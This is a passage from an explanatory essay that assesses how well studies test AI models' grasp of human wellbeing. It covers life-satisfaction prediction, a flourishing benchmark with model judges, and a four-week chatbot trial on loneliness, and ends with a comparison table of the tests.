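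A model can thus show where disagreement is greatest while badly understating how much there is. Powdthavee also found that the models often misestimated how many people were very dissatisfied. If such a model predicted how satisfied people would be after leaving tax offices to open bakeries, its forecasts might run from 6 to 8, giving the daughter little warning that she could end up at 3.

When Powdthavee deleted income from 2,000 people's profiles, Claude's answers still varied more for poorer people, by almost exactly as much as before. The profiles still included details such as education, occupation and recent hardship, which presumably gave the model much of the same information.

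The spread is narrow partly because the models had to answer as each person "would most likely answer", with a single whole number. If two people have identical profiles and one says 2 and the other 8, no single number can be right for both. The regressions in the study also gave too narrow a spread, so the problem isn't peculiar to language models. In a fairer test of whether a model understands disagreement, the model would give the probability of each answer from 1 to 10. Powdthavee cites earlier evidence that language models describe a population's range of answers better than they simulate it, so they may do better on such a test.

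### A benchmark for flourishing

Other researchers score the advice that AI systems give. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, wrote or collected 1,229 questions about seven parts of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 70% of the questions have correct answers, and many of these come from existing exams in subjects like anatomy and philosophy. For the rest, models give advice, and other language models acting as experts judge it by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable.

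The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores together and takes the seventh root. A very low score in one area lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. Of the 28 models, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 72 out of 100. None reached the researchers' target of 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

The benchmark takes its idea of flourishing mostly from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. The program's director, Tyler VanderWeele, named five areas that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, and added financial security because it helps sustain them. He regarded religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a basic part of it. The benchmark still makes faith a seventh area, drawing on research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. The technology company Gloo directed the work on the benchmark.

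This choice affects the results considerably. The models averaged 35 for faith and 81 for finances, and without faith, o3's overall score would rise from 72 to 78. People are divided over whether faith is central to a good life, but the benchmark gives it the same weight for everyone, and that weight is set before any model is tested.

The judges are another weak point. One of them, GPT-4o mini, scored only 53 on the benchmark. On character, models averaged 32% on the questions with correct answers, which were about moral scenarios, but the judges gave their advice an average score of 87. The models may give better advice than their answers to those questions suggest, or the judges may score too generously. Asking people who had received the advice would help show which.

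Hilliard and colleagues say they don't assess how well their seven areas apply across cultures. They also measure what a model writes, not what happens to people who follow its advice. The benchmark is useful for finding advice that ignores large parts of life, such as a reply about the bakery that mentions only profit. But a model could score 100 without correctly predicting anyone's judgement.

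### Four weeks with a chatbot

To learn whether people end up better off, researchers have to follow them over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

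The researchers measured how lonely people felt, how much they socialised, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot, and whether their use had become compulsive. On average, people finished the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who could choose any topic. Most of these differences were a few hundredths of a point on four- or five-point scales.

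People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. But the researchers didn't assign people to different amounts of use. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

The same problem affects the comparison between voice and text. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. The voice probably caused some of that difference. People who spent equally long on the two versions may therefore differ in other ways, and comparing them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

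The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small fall in loneliness could have come from the holidays or the time of year, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. In an earlier week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell over the week in the control group. On most days the chatbot users were still less lonely after their session than the control group, so the chatbot did seem to help, but comparing users only with their earlier selves would have exaggerated the effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) includes a control group, randomly assigning some people to the companion chatbot Replika and others to an activity without AI.

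These trials come closest to measuring whether people are later better off, but the researchers chose the standards. Loneliness is a fairly safe standard, since few people want to feel lonely. Socialising is less safe, because someone who spent a happy month reading at home would appear to have got worse. The trials also don't test whether a chatbot understands people, since it could reduce loneliness without being able to predict how its users judge their lives.

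### Putting the checks together

A designer could combine all four checks in one trial. Suppose several hundred people in different countries are thinking of leaving secure jobs. Each person first names the measures that would show the decision had gone well, such as mood, savings or time with family. The system, which has learned from other people, then estimates how likely each possible rating is for each person a year later. A randomly chosen half of the participants receive its advice.

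The designer can test the system's predictions on the people who don't get its advice. Of those it gave a 30% chance of a rating of 3 or lower, about 30% should report one, both overall and within each country. Comparing this half with the half that gets the advice shows whether the advice helped. The designer should use the measures people chose at the start and also ask which ones they would choose now, since the system might have persuaded them to accept easier ones.

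This would take at least a year and a lot of money, while a benchmark can score 28 models without recruiting anyone. Each existing test covers part of what needs to be tested.

| Test | New people | Countries and groups | Disagreement | Later better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text scenarios (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Partly: new scenarios, not necessarily new people | No: a typical American's view | No: discarded | Not tested |
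| Video, emotions (Mazeika and colleagues) | Partly: new clips, not necessarily new people | No | Partly: kept in the data, mostly ignored in the accuracy score | Not tested |
| Video, pleasantness (Mazeika and colleagues) | Partly: as above | No | No: discarded | Not tested |
| 64 countries (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | Tested: language models did worse than regression | Tested: models flattened the differences | Tested: worst for the least satisfied | Not tested |
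| 66 countries and territories (Powdthavee) | Tested, mainly for groups | Tested: broad patterns right, details often wrong | Tested: spread too narrow, its pattern largely kept | Not tested |
| Flourishing benchmark (Hilliard and colleagues) | No: language models judge | No | No: one set of seven areas for everyone | Not tested |
| Chatbot trial (Fang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly: real outcomes, but no group without a chatbot and standards the researchers chose |
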